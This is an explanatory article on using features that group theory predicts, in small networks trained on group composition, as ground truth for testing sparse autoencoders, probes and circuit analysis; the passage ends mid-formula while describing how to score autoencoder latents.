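# Features derived from group theory as ground truth for testing interpretability methods

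## Why do interpretability methods lack a ground truth, and what is a derived feature?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer uses weights, which are set during training, to compute a long list of numbers called activations. People can't simply read the weights to learn what the network does, so interpretability research tries to find out. It usually studies features, which are properties of the input that a network represents in its activations and uses in its computation. In a language model, one feature might be whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

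Researchers have several methods for finding features, but they mostly lack a ground truth, meaning a correct answer about a network's features or algorithm that they know independently of the method under test. Without one, they can't tell when a method's result is convincing but wrong. Small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the whole numbers under addition modulo 7, are a rare exception. Mathematicians have proved, under stated assumptions, which features training will produce in these networks. A derived feature is one that a theorem predicts from the task, the data and the training rule, before anyone looks inside the trained network.

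### Three methods and how people judge them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in activations that a researcher has recorded at one place in a network over many inputs. The idea behind it is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that activations are sums of feature directions, of which only a few are active on any input. In the version that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, set out, the SAE converts an activation **a** with n entries into m new numbers,

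f = ReLU(W_enc(**a** − b_dec) + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and then rebuilds the activation as **â** = W_dec f + b_dec. Usually m is much larger than n. Each of the m units is a latent, and its direction is one column of W_dec. Training lowers the squared difference between **a** and **â** plus a penalty on the size of f, which pushes most latents to zero. Out comes a dictionary of directions and, for each input, a short list of the active ones. An SAE passes for a good one when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, when few latents are active at once, and when a person or another language model can write a label for a latent that predicts when it will fire.

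None of these checks compares the latents with the network's own features. Makelov and colleagues point out that they cannot, because people train SAEs to find out what those features are. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) explains that if the dictionary of directions were known, a classical theorem shows that one could recover the active features on each input from surprisingly few measurements. An SAE has to infer both the dictionary and the activity. Classical results cover that harder problem too, up to relabelling and rescaling the directions, provided that the activity is exactly sparse and the combinations of active features are varied enough. Features in real networks tend to occur together, so their combinations are not varied enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, adds that no general theorem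 guarantees that the recovered features are unique or complete. Failing to find a latent for a feature also proves little, because the researcher may only have picked the wrong layer or dictionary size.

The usual checks can give handicapped SAEs nearly the same scores as fully trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on activations from the small language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with deliberately handicapped versions, whose directions or firing patterns were fixed at random or held near a random starting point. The handicapped versions scored 0.87 for the quality of their labels, against 0.90 for the full SAEs. When latents were used to edit facts in the model, the handicapped versions scored 0.73 and the full SAEs 0.72. One of the handicaps is mild, since it lets each direction turn by about 37 degrees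 from where it started, which leaves room for learning. Even so, scores this close cannot show that an SAE has found anything in particular. Some of the measures are also unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite, and found two that at some settings fell as training went on, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one.

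A probe is a simpler instrument. The researcher picks a property, labels many inputs with it, and trains a small classifier or regression to read the property from the activations. Levine's example uses incomplete sentences such as "The keys on the table". The probe computes a linear function of the activation at the last word, and a value above a threshold should mean that the subject is plural. The probe succeeds if it is accurate on inputs it was not trained on. But a probe can read a property from the activations even if the network doesn't use it. To show that the network uses the property, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by activation patching, which replaces that part of the activation with its value on a different input and measures whether the behaviour changes. A probe also tests only for the property the researcher chose. Searching a large dictionary for a latent that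 tracks some property raises a statistical problem. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) notes that among thousands of candidates, many will appear to match by chance alone.

Circuit analysis is an attempt to identify which parts of a network compute a behaviour, and by what algorithm. In the standard example, Wang and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". They traced the answer to several groups of attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some detect the repeated name, others use that signal to steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. Researchers can now automate part of this work. The basic step, which Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) describe in *SAGE*, is to replace what passes along one connection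 in the network with what would have passed on an altered input, and record how much the output changes. The connections that change the output most form the circuit, which is successful if it reproduces the behaviour alone and if damage to it destroys the behaviour.

However, the result depends on several choices. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) lists, among others, how finely one divides the network, what one patches in, how one measures the output and where one sets the threshold. It also reports a finding by Hanna and colleagues that a recovered circuit can overlap heavily with the reference circuit and still fail to behave like the network, which is a concern for anyone who grades circuits against a published one.

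### Groups, and why they help

A group is a set with a rule, ⋆, for combining any two of its members into a member of the set. The rule is associative, meaning (a ⋆ b) ⋆ c equals a ⋆ (b ⋆ c). One member, the identity, leaves every member unchanged when combined with it, and every member has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity.

The numbers 0 to 6 form a group under addition modulo 7, which works like addition on a clock with seven hours, so 3 + 5 gives 1 instead of 8. The identity is 0, and the inverse of 3 is 4. Each number also corresponds to a rotation of a circle, with 1 as a seventh of a full turn, or about 51.4 degrees. Adding two numbers then corresponds to doing their rotations one after the other. For example, 3 is a rotation of 154.3 degrees and 5 is a rotation of 257.1 degrees. Together they make 411.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus the 51.4 degrees for 1.

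The step can also be two or three sevenths of a turn, and the arithmetic still works. The number of sevenths per step is called the frequency. Frequencies above 3 add nothing new; for example, five sevenths of a turn forwards is the same as two sevenths backwards. Apart from frequency 0, which assigns every number no turn, that leaves three distinct ways to represent the group as rotations, with frequencies 1, 2 and 3.

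These pictures are examples of representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. A representation is irreducible, or an irrep, if no change of coordinates splits all its matrices into smaller independent blocks. For addition modulo 7, the irreps are the frequencies.

The six permutations of three objects show why matrices are necessary, because the order in which they are applied matters. Swapping the first two places of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. Each permutation can be written as a 3×3 matrix of zeros and ones. All six matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged, so a block of size one splits off. This block is the trivial irrep, which assigns the number 1 to every permutation. The remaining block is an irrep of dimension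 2, in which the permutations act on a plane as the symmetries of an equilateral triangle, with three rotations (one of them by zero degrees) and three reflections. The group has one other irrep, the sign, which assigns −1 to each of the three swaps and +1 to the other three permutations.

The dimensions are 1, 1 and 2, and their squares add up to the size of the group: 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) gives the general rule, which holds if the matrices can use a rich enough number system. The real numbers are enough for the six permutations, but addition modulo 7 needs complex numbers, over which each of the seven frequencies from 0 to 6 counts separately and has dimension 1. With only real numbers, frequencies 2 and 5 merge into a single 2×2 rotation matrix whose four entries contain only a cosine and a sine, and the squares no longer add up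 to 7.

The squares count matrix entries. An irrep of dimension d has d² entries, and each one is a function on the group because its value depends on the group element. For the six permutations, every function on the group is a weighted sum of the 1 + 1 + 4 entries. So any list of six numbers, one per permutation, splits in exactly one way into a part from the trivial irrep, a part from the sign and a part from the triangle. This splitting is the group Fourier transform, and the space that belongs to one irrep is its isotypic component. The isotypic component of the sign contains all multiples of the list with +1 for the three even permutations and −1 for the swaps. For addition modulo 7, the group Fourier transform is the ordinary Fourier transform, which splits a list of seven numbers into a constant and three waves.

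In the group composition task, a network receives two elements of a group and has to predict their product. Each input is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which element it is, so the inputs carry no information about the group's structure. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a network in which each neuron has three lists of weights: one for the left input, one for the right input and one for the output. Each list has one weight per group element. The neuron adds its weights for the two inputs, squares the sum, and multiplies its output list by the result. Each list is a function on the group and so has a Fourier transform, which makes it possible to check claims about the network's features by calculation.

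Waves are useful here because they can separate the right answer from the wrong ones. Suppose that a network scores each candidate answer c for the sum a + b modulo 7 by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7), where k is a frequency. The right answer scores 1, and the best wrong answer scores 0.62. When the scores for all three frequencies are added, the right answer scores 3 and each of the six wrong ones scores −0.5. School trigonometry explains why this works. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues took apart a small network trained on addition modulo 113 and discovered that gradient descent, the standard procedure of adjusting weights step by step to lower the error, arrives at this method unaided.

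### Four sources of ground truth

The simplest way to know the features is to plant them. An experimenter draws thousands of random directions, adds a few at a time to make artificial activations, and gives these to an SAE. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is a benchmark of this type. Korznikov and colleagues planted their own features and found that three of four SAE designs recovered fewer than a tenth of them in the more realistic of two settings. Such a failure is hard to dismiss, but a success would be weaker evidence, because the artificial activations obey the linear representation hypothesis by construction and no network computed anything with them.

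One can instead build the answer into the weights. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The transformer performs a real computation, and the programmer knows all of it. But its weights come from a compiler rather than from training, so a method that works on them may not work on trained weights.

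For trained networks, the most common substitute for ground truth is earlier human analysis. Makelov and colleagues treated the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences as settled, described each sentence by three attributes (the two names and their order), and computed a direction for every value of each attribute. They then judged SAEs by comparing them with this supervised dictionary. They acknowledge that an SAE might have found something useful that doesn't match the concepts a human would choose. Venhoff and colleagues describe the field as stuck in a trade-off between toy models, whose features people define in advance, and realistic tasks, which require a lot of prior work on the circuit. They avoid that work by finding the relevant components automatically, but their ground truth then depends on another interpretability method, so they call it approximate.

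Researchers can also disagree about how a network works. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on the permutations of five objects, among other groups, and concluded that the networks multiply representation matrices. They offered four lines of evidence, including experiments in which performance collapsed when they removed the components identified in their account. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Stander and colleagues later analyzed networks trained under identical conditions and found a different algorithm, which uses cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. If careful researchers can disagree about a network this small, a reference circuit in GPT-2 is an unreliable standard for testing interpretability methods.

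Features can also be derived mathematically. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives the weights that give a network the largest margin, which is the gap between the right answer and its closest rival for a given overall size of weights. Those weights consist of frequencies for modular addition and of irreps for other groups, and He and colleagues reach a similar result by analyzing training itself. The prediction depends on the training rule as much as on the group, because the task alone does not determine the features. Morwani and colleagues construct a network that gets every sum right without tidy frequencies, but its margin is smaller and training does not produce it.

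This source of ground truth is unusual because the network learns its features by ordinary gradient descent, as a language model does, yet we can derive those features from a theorem without looking inside the network. The experimenter picks the group, the architecture and the training procedure, but not the features. As He and colleagues stress, the features in their setting are "not prescribed a priori". Deriving them from a theorem also avoids a circularity found in the rest of the field. Chughtai and colleagues, for example, compared their networks with a "known ground truth" that they had obtained by reverse engineering. Because a theorem does not depend on any interpretability method, a disagreement with it cannot be blamed on a mistaken reference analysis. Either the method is wrong or the theorem's assumptions do not hold for the network in question.

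That plea will sometimes be fair, because He and colleagues prove their result for an idealised, continuous version of gradient descent, for neurons that square their input, and for a network that trains on the complete table of products. Chughtai and colleagues trained on 40 percent of the table, with ReLU neurons and a penalty on large weights. For a general group, the theorem also predicts only that each neuron will have a single irrep (together with its mirror image, as with frequencies 2 and 5), not which one. That depends on the random starting weights, and Levine says researchers still discover it only after the fact. A derived feature is therefore a member of a list known beforehand, but researchers still have to look at the trained weights to learn which members are present.

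This ground truth raises two questions. The first is whether networks trained in practice follow the theorems closely enough that we can blame the method when an SAE, a probe or a circuit analysis disagrees with the prediction. The second is whether anyone can derive a similar ground truth for a language model. A group's multiplication table is small and symmetric throughout. Since text has no such table, a derivation would have to find structure in the statistics of language that is strong enough to take its place.

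## What do the theorems predict, and do trained networks comply?

For the group composition task, researchers can check three main results against trained networks. Morwani and colleagues describe the network with the largest margin, and He and colleagues follow training from a random start. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) predicts the order in which a network learns its features.

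### One irrep per neuron

All three results concern a network with one hidden layer. In the simplest version, a neuron with weights u for the left input a, v for the right input b and w for the output adds (u_a + v_b)² w_c to the score of each candidate answer c. The network's margin is the smallest lead, across all input pairs, of the correct answer over the highest-scoring wrong answer.

Doubling every weight multiplies all the scores by eight, so margins are only comparable between networks whose weights have the same overall size. Morwani and colleagues measure this size with the L2,3 norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the cubed Euclidean lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. The cubed lengths also grow eightfold when the weights double, which lets the researchers find the best single neurons first and then combine them freely into a network.

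For addition modulo a prime p greater than 2, they prove that a network of size 1 with at least 4(p − 1) neurons has a largest possible margin of

γ* = √(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)).

In any network that reaches this margin, each active neuron has a single frequency k, and its weights are

u_a = λ cos(2πka/p + α), v_b = λ cos(2πkb/p + β), w_c = λ cos(2πkc/p + α + β).

Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 also appears in at least one neuron. When p = 7, for example, 24 neurons are enough and the largest margin is about 0.017.

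A second theorem covers groups whose irreps can all be written with real matrices, provided that they pass a test. The test uses the trace χ(g) of each irrep's matrix for the group element g, which is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. For every g except the identity, the sum of d^1.5 χ(g) over all non-trivial irreps must be negative, where d is the irrep's dimension. If the network also has at least 2Σd³ neurons, its largest margin is

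γ* = 2 / (3√(3|G|) · Σd^2.5),

where |G| is the number of elements in the group and both sums leave out the trivial irrep. The weights of each neuron then lie in the isotypic component of one non-trivial irrep, and every non-trivial irrep appears somewhere in the network.

The six permutations of three objects pass the test. Their non-trivial irreps are the sign, with d = 1, and the triangle, with d = 2. For a swap, the sign is −1 and the reflection of the triangle has trace 0, so the sum is −1. For a rotation of the triangle by 120 degrees, the sign is +1 and the trace is −1, so the sum is 1 − 2.83 = −1.83. The theorem requires 18 neurons and gives a margin of about 0.024. The permutations of four and five objects also pass. For general finite groups, Morwani and colleagues report a weaker result, in which each neuron still has a single irrep but only some irreps appear in the network.

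A short calculation shows why neurons specialize in a single frequency. In modular addition, a neuron's average contribution to the margin is proportional to a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of the neuron's three Fourier coefficients at that frequency, one from each list. If a neuron divides the squared length of each list equally between two frequencies, each coefficient shrinks by a factor of √2, so each product shrinks by a factor of about 2.83. The two products add up to only about 0.71 of what the neuron would contribute with a single frequency.

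This result describes the network with the largest margin, which training might not find. Morwani and colleagues rely on an earlier proof by Wei and colleagues that, as the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the networks that minimize the penalized loss approach the largest margin. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent reaches such a minimum.

He and colleagues analyze training itself, fixing the length of each list at 1, multiplying each neuron's output by a small constant a, and training only the directions of the lists. Their loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, which is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. While the scores are small, this loss is almost a linear function of them. If it were exactly linear, each neuron would train independently of the others, and training would increase the same kind of triple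 product that determines the margin. They prove that, under this linear approximation, each neuron ends up with one non-trivial irrep and its mirror image, while its other components shrink to zero. This happens with probability one over the random starting weights, for every finite group and any number of neurons.

The theorem describes where neurons end up after unlimited time under an approximate loss, but He and colleagues' bound on the difference between the true and approximate training paths grows exponentially with time. Under the approximate loss, reducing a changes a neuron's speed but not its path, so for a small enough a, neurons trained on the true loss also come close to a single irrep before the approximation becomes inaccurate. The theorem doesn't cover what would happen if the directions went on training after that. He and colleagues avoid the problem by freezing the directions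 and then training only the scale of the outputs.

Morwani and colleagues trained a network with 500 neurons on addition modulo 71 and measured how much of each neuron's squared Fourier magnitude lay at its strongest frequency. With squared activations and the L2,3 penalty, the share was almost exactly 1 for every neuron after training. With ReLU activations and an ordinary L2 penalty, it was mostly around 0.9. They also trained networks with squared activations on the permutations of three, four and five objects. These networks had 30, 200 and 2,000 neurons, more than the 18, 126 and 1,190 the theorem requires. After training, each neuron was concentrated in a single irrep, and the margins approached the predicted values.

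However, the experimenters kept doubling these networks' learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, because the gradient shrinks exponentially once a network fits its data. The rate rose from 0.05 to 51.2 for addition modulo 71, and to 1,638.4 for the permutations of three and four objects. The experiments are good evidence about where training is heading, but an ordinary run may stop well before it gets there.

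He and colleagues tested their prediction on a non-commutative group of 21 elements, which has three irreps of dimension 1 and two of dimension 3. They plotted the Fourier coefficients of the top 20 neurons, and each had weight in one irrep and its complex conjugate and almost none elsewhere. This agrees with the theorem, although a plot of 20 selected neurons is weaker evidence than Morwani and colleagues' measurement of every neuron.

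### How a neuron's three lists fit together

The theorems also predict that, for modular addition, the phase of a neuron's output list (how far its wave is shifted) must equal the sum of its two input phases, as in the formulas above. To check this, He and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 neurons on a group equivalent to addition modulo 15. They plotted each neuron's output phase against the sum of its input phases, and the points lay close to the diagonal.

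An irrep of dimension d > 1 has a d × d matrix of Fourier coefficients instead of a single number. He and colleagues prove that training reduces each of these matrices to rank one, making it the product of a column and a row of numbers. The largest irrep of the permutations of five objects has dimension 6, so this reduces the number of free parameters in its matrix from 36 to 11.

The matrices for the three lists must also fit together. For real irreps, He and colleagues' conditions mean that three vectors **p**, **q** and **r** of length d describe the whole neuron. Up to scale, the left input's matrix is **pq**ᵀ, the right input's is **rp**ᵀ and the output's is **rq**ᵀ. Multiplying the right input's matrix by the left input's gives the output's matrix, up to scale, because **p**ᵀ**p** is a number. In the experiment with 21 elements, their measure of this alignment rose to 1 during training.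 The ratio of each matrix's second singular value to its first, which is zero for a rank-one matrix, fell towards 0.

The network could still get wrong answers, because its accuracy depends on how the neurons' contributions add up. He and colleagues prove that they add up correctly in very wide networks for Abelian groups, where the order in which elements are combined doesn't matter, provided that every non-trivial irrep differs from its mirror image. For other groups they have only experimental evidence, including a network that reached perfect accuracy on the group with 21 elements.

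Their proof for Abelian groups assumes that both inputs use the same list of weights and gives an exact formula for the scores. Up to a constant and an overall scale, the right answer a + b scores 2, while a + a and b + b each score 1. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the right answer 1 scores 2, the wrong answers 6 and 3 score 1, and the other four score 0. In Morwani and colleagues' maximum-margin network, all the wrong answers score the same. The difference comes from the shared list. If the inputs had separate lists with independent random phases, the extra scores for a + a and b + b would average out to zero. Two networks can therefore have the same frequencies and the same rule connecting their phases but still give different scores.

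### Which irreps appear, and when

The theorems predict that each neuron ends up with one irrep, but not which one. He and colleagues describe the choice as a lottery in which every neuron starts with a little of each irrep, and training strengthens some and suppresses others. For Abelian groups, they prove that if the phases are aligned from the start and the input and output lists begin with equal magnitudes, the irrep with the largest initial coefficient becomes dominant and its lead grows exponentially.

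He and colleagues show that, with a uniformly random start and in the limit of a very wide network, the frequencies are uniformly distributed across neurons, and the phases are uniform and independent of the frequencies. In the network with 1,024 neurons, the seven pairs of mirror-image frequencies had nearly equal shares (an equal split would give each pair about 146 neurons). Morwani and colleagues also found a nearly uniform distribution over the 35 frequencies modulo 71, with both squared and ReLU activations.

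The result changes slightly when an irrep is its own complex conjugate, as happens in Abelian groups with an even number of elements. A neuron with such an irrep has a plus or minus sign instead of a continuous phase. He et al. observed this in a group of 30 elements, where one of the 29 non-trivial irreps is of this type.

Nobody has derived the full distribution for groups with larger irreps. When He and colleagues trained networks on the permutations of four objects, irreps of higher dimension ended up with more neurons, even though a neuron can reach a higher value of the triple product with an irrep of low dimension. They attribute this to an advantage that larger irreps have at the start of training. For the six permutations of three objects, the triangle's isotypic component has four of the six dimensions, so a random list has on average two thirds of its squared length there and a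 sixth in the sign's component. Morwani and colleagues also found more neurons for larger irreps in their experiments on permutations.

According to the theorems, each neuron in a trained network must have one irrep, shared by its three lists, and those lists must align. The neuron's particular irrep and phase can differ between runs. If the irrep has dimension 2 or more, the vectors **p**, **q** and **r** can also differ, because the theorem doesn't specify a basis within the irrep.

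In a narrow network, chance also determines which irreps are present. If each neuron's frequency is drawn uniformly at random from the 56 available for addition modulo 113, a network with 100 neurons will miss about nine frequencies on average, while one with 500 will almost always have all 56. Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks learned different sets of irreps in different runs, so a researcher can't assume that a given network contains every irrep.

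Marchetti and colleagues add a prediction about time. In their task, the network receives a sequence of k group elements and must output their product. With k = 2, this is the ordinary group composition task. They start from a fixed list of numbers x, the encoding, and represent each element by rearranging the entries of x according to that element. The network starts with weights close to zero and trains on squared error over every possible sequence.

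Their analysis uses alternating gradient flow, a theory that Kunin and several co-authors published in 2025. The theory divides the neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still near zero, and active ones, which affect the output. Training alternates between two phases. First, the weights of each dormant neuron slowly turn towards the direction that best matches the error left by the active neurons. The weights of the best-matched neurons then grow quickly and reduce the loss, which leaves a new error for the rest to match. The loss therefore falls in steps, with a long plateau before each drop.

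For the group composition task, Marchetti and colleagues prove that the next irrep to attract the neurons is the one, among those not yet learned, with the largest value of

‖x̂[ρ]‖^(k+1) / (C·d)^((k−1)/2).

Here x̂[ρ] is the encoding's matrix of Fourier coefficients for the irrep ρ, and ‖x̂[ρ]‖ is the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch a vector. The constant C is 1 for a real irrep and 2 otherwise. In modular addition with an odd modulus, C and d are the same for every non-trivial frequency, so the network should learn the frequencies from strongest to weakest in the encoding. For example, if an encoding modulo 7 has coefficients of size 2, 3 and 1 at frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the network should learn frequency 2 first, then 1, then 3.

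The theorem assumes that these values all differ. The usual experiments on modular addition encode each number as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which has equal strength at every frequency. The values therefore tie, and the theorem predicts no order among the frequencies.

Irreps of different dimension don't tie in this way. With the same kind of input for the six permutations, the formula gives the sign a value of 1 and the triangle a value of 0.71 when k = 2. The triangle's value falls to 0.25 when k = 5. Marchetti and colleagues conclude that networks tend to learn irreps of low dimension first, and that this tendency is hard to see with only two inputs. Their conclusion is compatible with He and colleagues' finding, because the irrep a network learns first need not be the one with the most neurons.

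Marchetti and colleagues assume in their argument that once neurons become active, they keep their irrep while the loss falls, but they prove this only for part of the loss. In experiments, neurons came closer to this behavior when the starting weights were smaller. The trained networks learned irreps one at a time, but the researchers had often chosen encodings with well-separated strengths to make the steps clear. They also note that a network may never learn an irrep whose coefficient is very small.

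Marchetti and colleagues' construction for solving addition modulo n exactly needs (k + 1)·2^(k−1) neurons per frequency, where k is the number of inputs and a frequency and its mirror image count as one. Modulo 7, that is 18 neurons for two inputs and 288 for five. In 2,205 training runs across 21 group sizes, 21 widths and five sequence lengths, the width at which networks succeeded grew in line with this figure. Somewhat narrower networks often performed well with partial solutions, so good performance doesn't guarantee that a network has learned every irrep.

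### From the theorems to ordinary networks

The three results rest on different assumptions:

| | Morwani and colleagues | He and colleagues | Marchetti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Addition modulo an odd prime, or real irreps that pass the trace test | Any finite group; for uniform frequencies, Abelian with no non-trivial irrep that is its own mirror image | Any finite group |
| Input | A single 1 in a list of zeros | A single 1 in a list of zeros | An encoding with mean zero and distinct values in the formula |
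| Activation | Square | Square | Polynomial of degree k |
| Data | Complete table | Complete table | Every sequence of length k |
| Loss | Cross-entropy with a vanishing L2,3 penalty | Cross-entropy, approximated for small scores | Squared error |
| Starting weights | Any, since the result is about the best network | Random directions with a small output scale | Random and close to zero |
| Width | At least 4(p − 1) or 2Σd³ neurons | Any; very wide for uniform frequencies | For two inputs, 12d³ neurons per irrep are enough |

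Interpretability researchers usually study networks that violate several of these assumptions at once. For example, Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with ReLU activations on an incomplete table.

The missing data is the hardest problem for the mathematics. The proofs separate the irreps by summing over the whole group, which cancels the terms that mix different irreps. For example, the product of cos(2πg/7) and cos(4πg/7), which have frequencies 1 and 2, sums to 0 over all seven values of g. Without g = 0, the sum is −1. Training on part of the table leaves many such remainders, which could push a neuron towards a mixture of irreps. He and colleagues list the split between training and test data as an open problem, including grokking, in which a network performs well on its training data long before it performs well on new data.

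The ReLU network modulo 71 came close to the prediction, with about 0.9 of each neuron's squared Fourier magnitude at one frequency, but none of the three theorems explains the remainder. Marchetti and colleagues trained networks with several activations on modular addition, and ReLU gave a similar order of learning to the polynomial activations in their theory. With tanh, an S-shaped activation, and two inputs, the network did not follow this order and seemed to learn several frequencies at once. Marchetti and colleagues point out that tanh has no squared term near zero, which is the term that multiplies the two inputs together. Earlier work on modular addition, cited by He and colleagues, found that the features persisted when the activation changed, as long as the new one had a quadratic component. The prediction therefore seems to depend more on whether an activation can multiply its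 inputs than on its exact shape.

None of the three theorems covers how transformers train. Marchetti and colleagues construct efficient solutions for deeper networks and for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time, but they do not prove that training finds them. They have partial evidence that it does for recurrent networks, whose weights roughly separated into blocks with one irrep each. For transformers, the evidence comes from reverse-engineering trained networks. Nanda and colleagues found frequencies in a one-layer transformer, and Chughtai and colleagues found irreps in both transformers and simpler networks. These observations make the prediction plausible, but they come from interpretability research, so unlike a theorem, they do not provide an independent ground truth for testing its methods.

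A theorem's prediction can be used directly for a network that meets the theorem's assumptions. For a ReLU network or a transformer trained on part of the group's multiplication table, the prediction is an extrapolation supported by observation. If an interpretability method disagrees with the prediction for such a network, a researcher has to take the Fourier transform of the network's weights and check that they match the prediction before concluding that the method is at fault.

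## How can a theorem be turned into a score for a method?

The theorems predict a neuron's weights, but an interpretability method returns something else, such as a dictionary of SAE latents. To compare the two, a researcher must identify which irreps the network learned, express the method's output in terms of those irreps, and work out what score a useless method would get.

### Certifying the network

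The check begins with each neuron's three lists of weights. The researcher subtracts the mean of each list, which removes the trivial irrep, and takes the group Fourier transform. For a list u and an irrep ρ of dimension d, He and colleagues define the coefficient as the d × d matrix

û[ρ] = (1/|G|) Σ_g u(g) ρ(g⁻¹).

The part of u's squared length that belongs to ρ is proportional to d times the sum of the squared magnitudes of the matrix entries. A neuron passes if almost all of each list belongs to the same irrep and its mirror image, and if the three matrices have the predicted rank and alignment. The irreps of the neurons that pass are the answer key for this network. The researcher should fix the tolerance before running the method under test. Most neurons in Morwani and colleagues' ReLU network would have failed if they had needed 99 percent at one frequency.

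An experiment in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) illustrates why the answer key has to come from the individual network. Rangamani trained a recurrent network with a tanh activation on 30 percent of the table for addition modulo 113, a setting that none of the three theorems covers. Most of the energy was at the same six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54) in the embedding (the weights that turn each input number into a vector), the hidden states and the unembedding (the weights that turn the last hidden state into scores). A method marked against all 56 possible frequencies would have lost points for missing 50 features that the network barely has. Other training runs produced six to eight frequencies.

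The Fourier transform shows what the weights contain, but a feature must also be used in the computation. When Rangamani removed any one of the six frequencies from the unembedding, accuracy stayed at 99.4 percent or higher, so a researcher who tested them one at a time might have concluded that none mattered. When the frequencies were removed cumulatively, accuracy was still 100 percent with two gone, but fell to 87.3 percent with three, 28.3 percent with four and chance level with all six. The remaining frequencies can compensate for a missing one, so a test of whether the model uses them has to remove several together.

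### The Fourier fraction

A researcher can also check the hidden activations directly. For modular addition, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, do this with a single number that they call the Fourier fraction. They run all p² input pairs through the network and record every hidden neuron in a table H, with one row per pair and one column per neuron. Then they compute

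A_H = ‖P_add H‖² / ‖C H‖²,

where C subtracts each neuron's mean, and P_add replaces each activation by the neuron's average over all pairs with the same sum before subtracting the mean. The fraction is 1 if every neuron responds only to a + b. A random direction scores 1/(p + 1) on average, which is about 0.03 for p = 31.

A network with exactly the predicted features scores well below 1. Take a neuron with a single frequency and equally strong waves for its two inputs, and call the angles of those waves x and y. After squaring, its activation is

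(cos x + cos y)² = 1 + ½ cos 2x + ½ cos 2y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y).

The four waves have mean squares of 1/8, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/2, and only cos(x + y) depends on the sum of the inputs. Its share of the total is 0.5/1.25, or 2/5, the value Kumar and Sankaranarayanan give for the maximum-margin network. The same calculation for a ReLU neuron without a bias gives about 0.114, so the target depends on the activation. It also depends on where in the network one measures. In a one-block transformer trained on addition modulo 113, the share rose by about 0.8 during training at the vector from which the network computes its scores.

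Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tested whether features can change while the training loss stays nearly flat. They trained 20 ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on addition modulo 31, each with new starting weights and a new random 80 percent of the addition table. Before these runs, they chose a window from update 4,500 to update 12,000. Throughout the window, every network classified all its training pairs correctly, and its training loss varied by less than 8 percent. Over the same updates, accuracy on the held-out pairs rose from zero to between 91.7 and 98.4 percent, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to about 0.115, very close to the 0.114 expected for ReLU neurons with one frequency each.

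The rise came mostly because the parts of the activations that don't depend only on the sum shrank. The energy of the part that depends only on the sum grew by 22 to 31 percent, while the total energy around the mean fell to about a fifth of its earlier value. The networks already had most of the useful structure when the window began, but it was small compared with the rest of the activations.

Their unusual training rule gives each update a fixed length, apart from weight decay, however small the gradient is, so the weights keep moving when the loss is flat. They also prove that features can improve at a nearly constant loss, but only from specially constructed starting weights. The effect is also sensitive to the settings. In separate runs, nine of ten networks modulo 23 met a joint criterion for the loss, the features and the accuracy, and none did modulo 47, 61 or 101. Still, one counterexample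 is enough to show that a flat loss does not guarantee that the features have settled. A researcher therefore has to certify the same saved copy of the weights that produced the activations given to the method. Otherwise an SAE could lose points because the network's features were not yet clean.

The Fourier fraction cannot replace the check on the weights. It pools all frequencies and neurons, so it doesn't show which frequency a neuron has, and it doesn't include the output weights.

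### Scoring a latent

Each direction in an SAE's dictionary is a list with one number per neuron. Neurons have no group structure, so the group Fourier transform can't be applied to this list. To get a list that can be transformed, the researcher runs every input pair (a, b) through the network, records the latent's activation f(a, b), and averages f over all pairs with the same product g. The resulting list F(g) has one entry per group element. For addition modulo 7, F(1) is the average over the seven pairs that add up to 1, such as (3, 5) and (0, 1).

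Averaging a neuron's activation over all pairs with a given product keeps the part that the theorems describe. The activation (u_a + v_b)² is the sum of u_a², v_b² and 2u_a v_b. The first two terms average to constants, and the third averages to a list in the same irrep as u and v. Averaging over all pairs with the same left input would be misleading because it keeps u_a². Squaring a wave doubles its frequency, so a neuron with frequency 5 would appear to have frequency 10. An embedding depends on only one input, so the researcher can use its list of values directly.

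Next, the list F has to be split among the irreps. The projector onto the isotypic component of ρ is

(P_ρ F)(g) = (d/|G|) Σ_h χ_ρ(h)* F(h⁻¹g),

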